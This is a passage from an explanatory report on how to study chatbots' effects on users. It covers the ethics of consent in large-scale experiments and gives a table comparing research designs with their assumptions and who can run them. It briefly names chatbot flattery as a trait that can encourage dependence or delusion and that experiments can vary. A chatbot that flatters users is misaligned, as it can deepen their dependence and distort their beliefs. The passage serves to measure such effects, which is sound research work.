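Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Asking permission for each one would be impractical, but a study of dependence or delusion is more intrusive than a test of a button's colour. A company could ask for consent before assigning people to versions and tell them that the versions differ in conversational style. A specific warning about flattery might protect them from it and change the result. If so, the company should tell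 them about the flattery after the test instead. Excluding minors and people in crisis reduces the risk to participants, but the test then can't show whether the version is safe for those groups.

### The main designs compared

The table lists what each design can identify if its key assumption holds.

| Design | What it identifies | Key assumption | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Whether a change in use predicts a later change in the person | No unmeasured event drives both | Anyone who can recruit a panel |
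| Conversation replay | The difference between two versions' next replies to the same messages | The replay matches the live product, and the openings are typical | The company, or outsiders with public or donated conversations |
| Interrupted time series | The reaction to a dated change | The earlier trend would have continued, with the same mix of people | Anyone with dated records |
| Difference-in-differences | The effect of early access on those who got it | Parallel trends and no anticipation | The company, or outsiders who know the launch dates and have outcome data |
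| A/B test | The effect of offering one version instead of another, on the outcomes measured | Random assignment, and little dropout related to the outcome | The company, or researchers with their own participants |
| Long-run holdout | The effect of a release and later updates over months or years | The random group stays on the old version, and both groups can still be followed | The company |
| Random encouragement | The effect of use on people who respond to encouragement | Encouragement works only through use and pushes nobody the other way | The company, or researchers with their own participants |
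| Experiment that varies one trait | The effect of that trait, such as flattery | Nothing else about the replies changes | The company, or researchers with their own chatbot |
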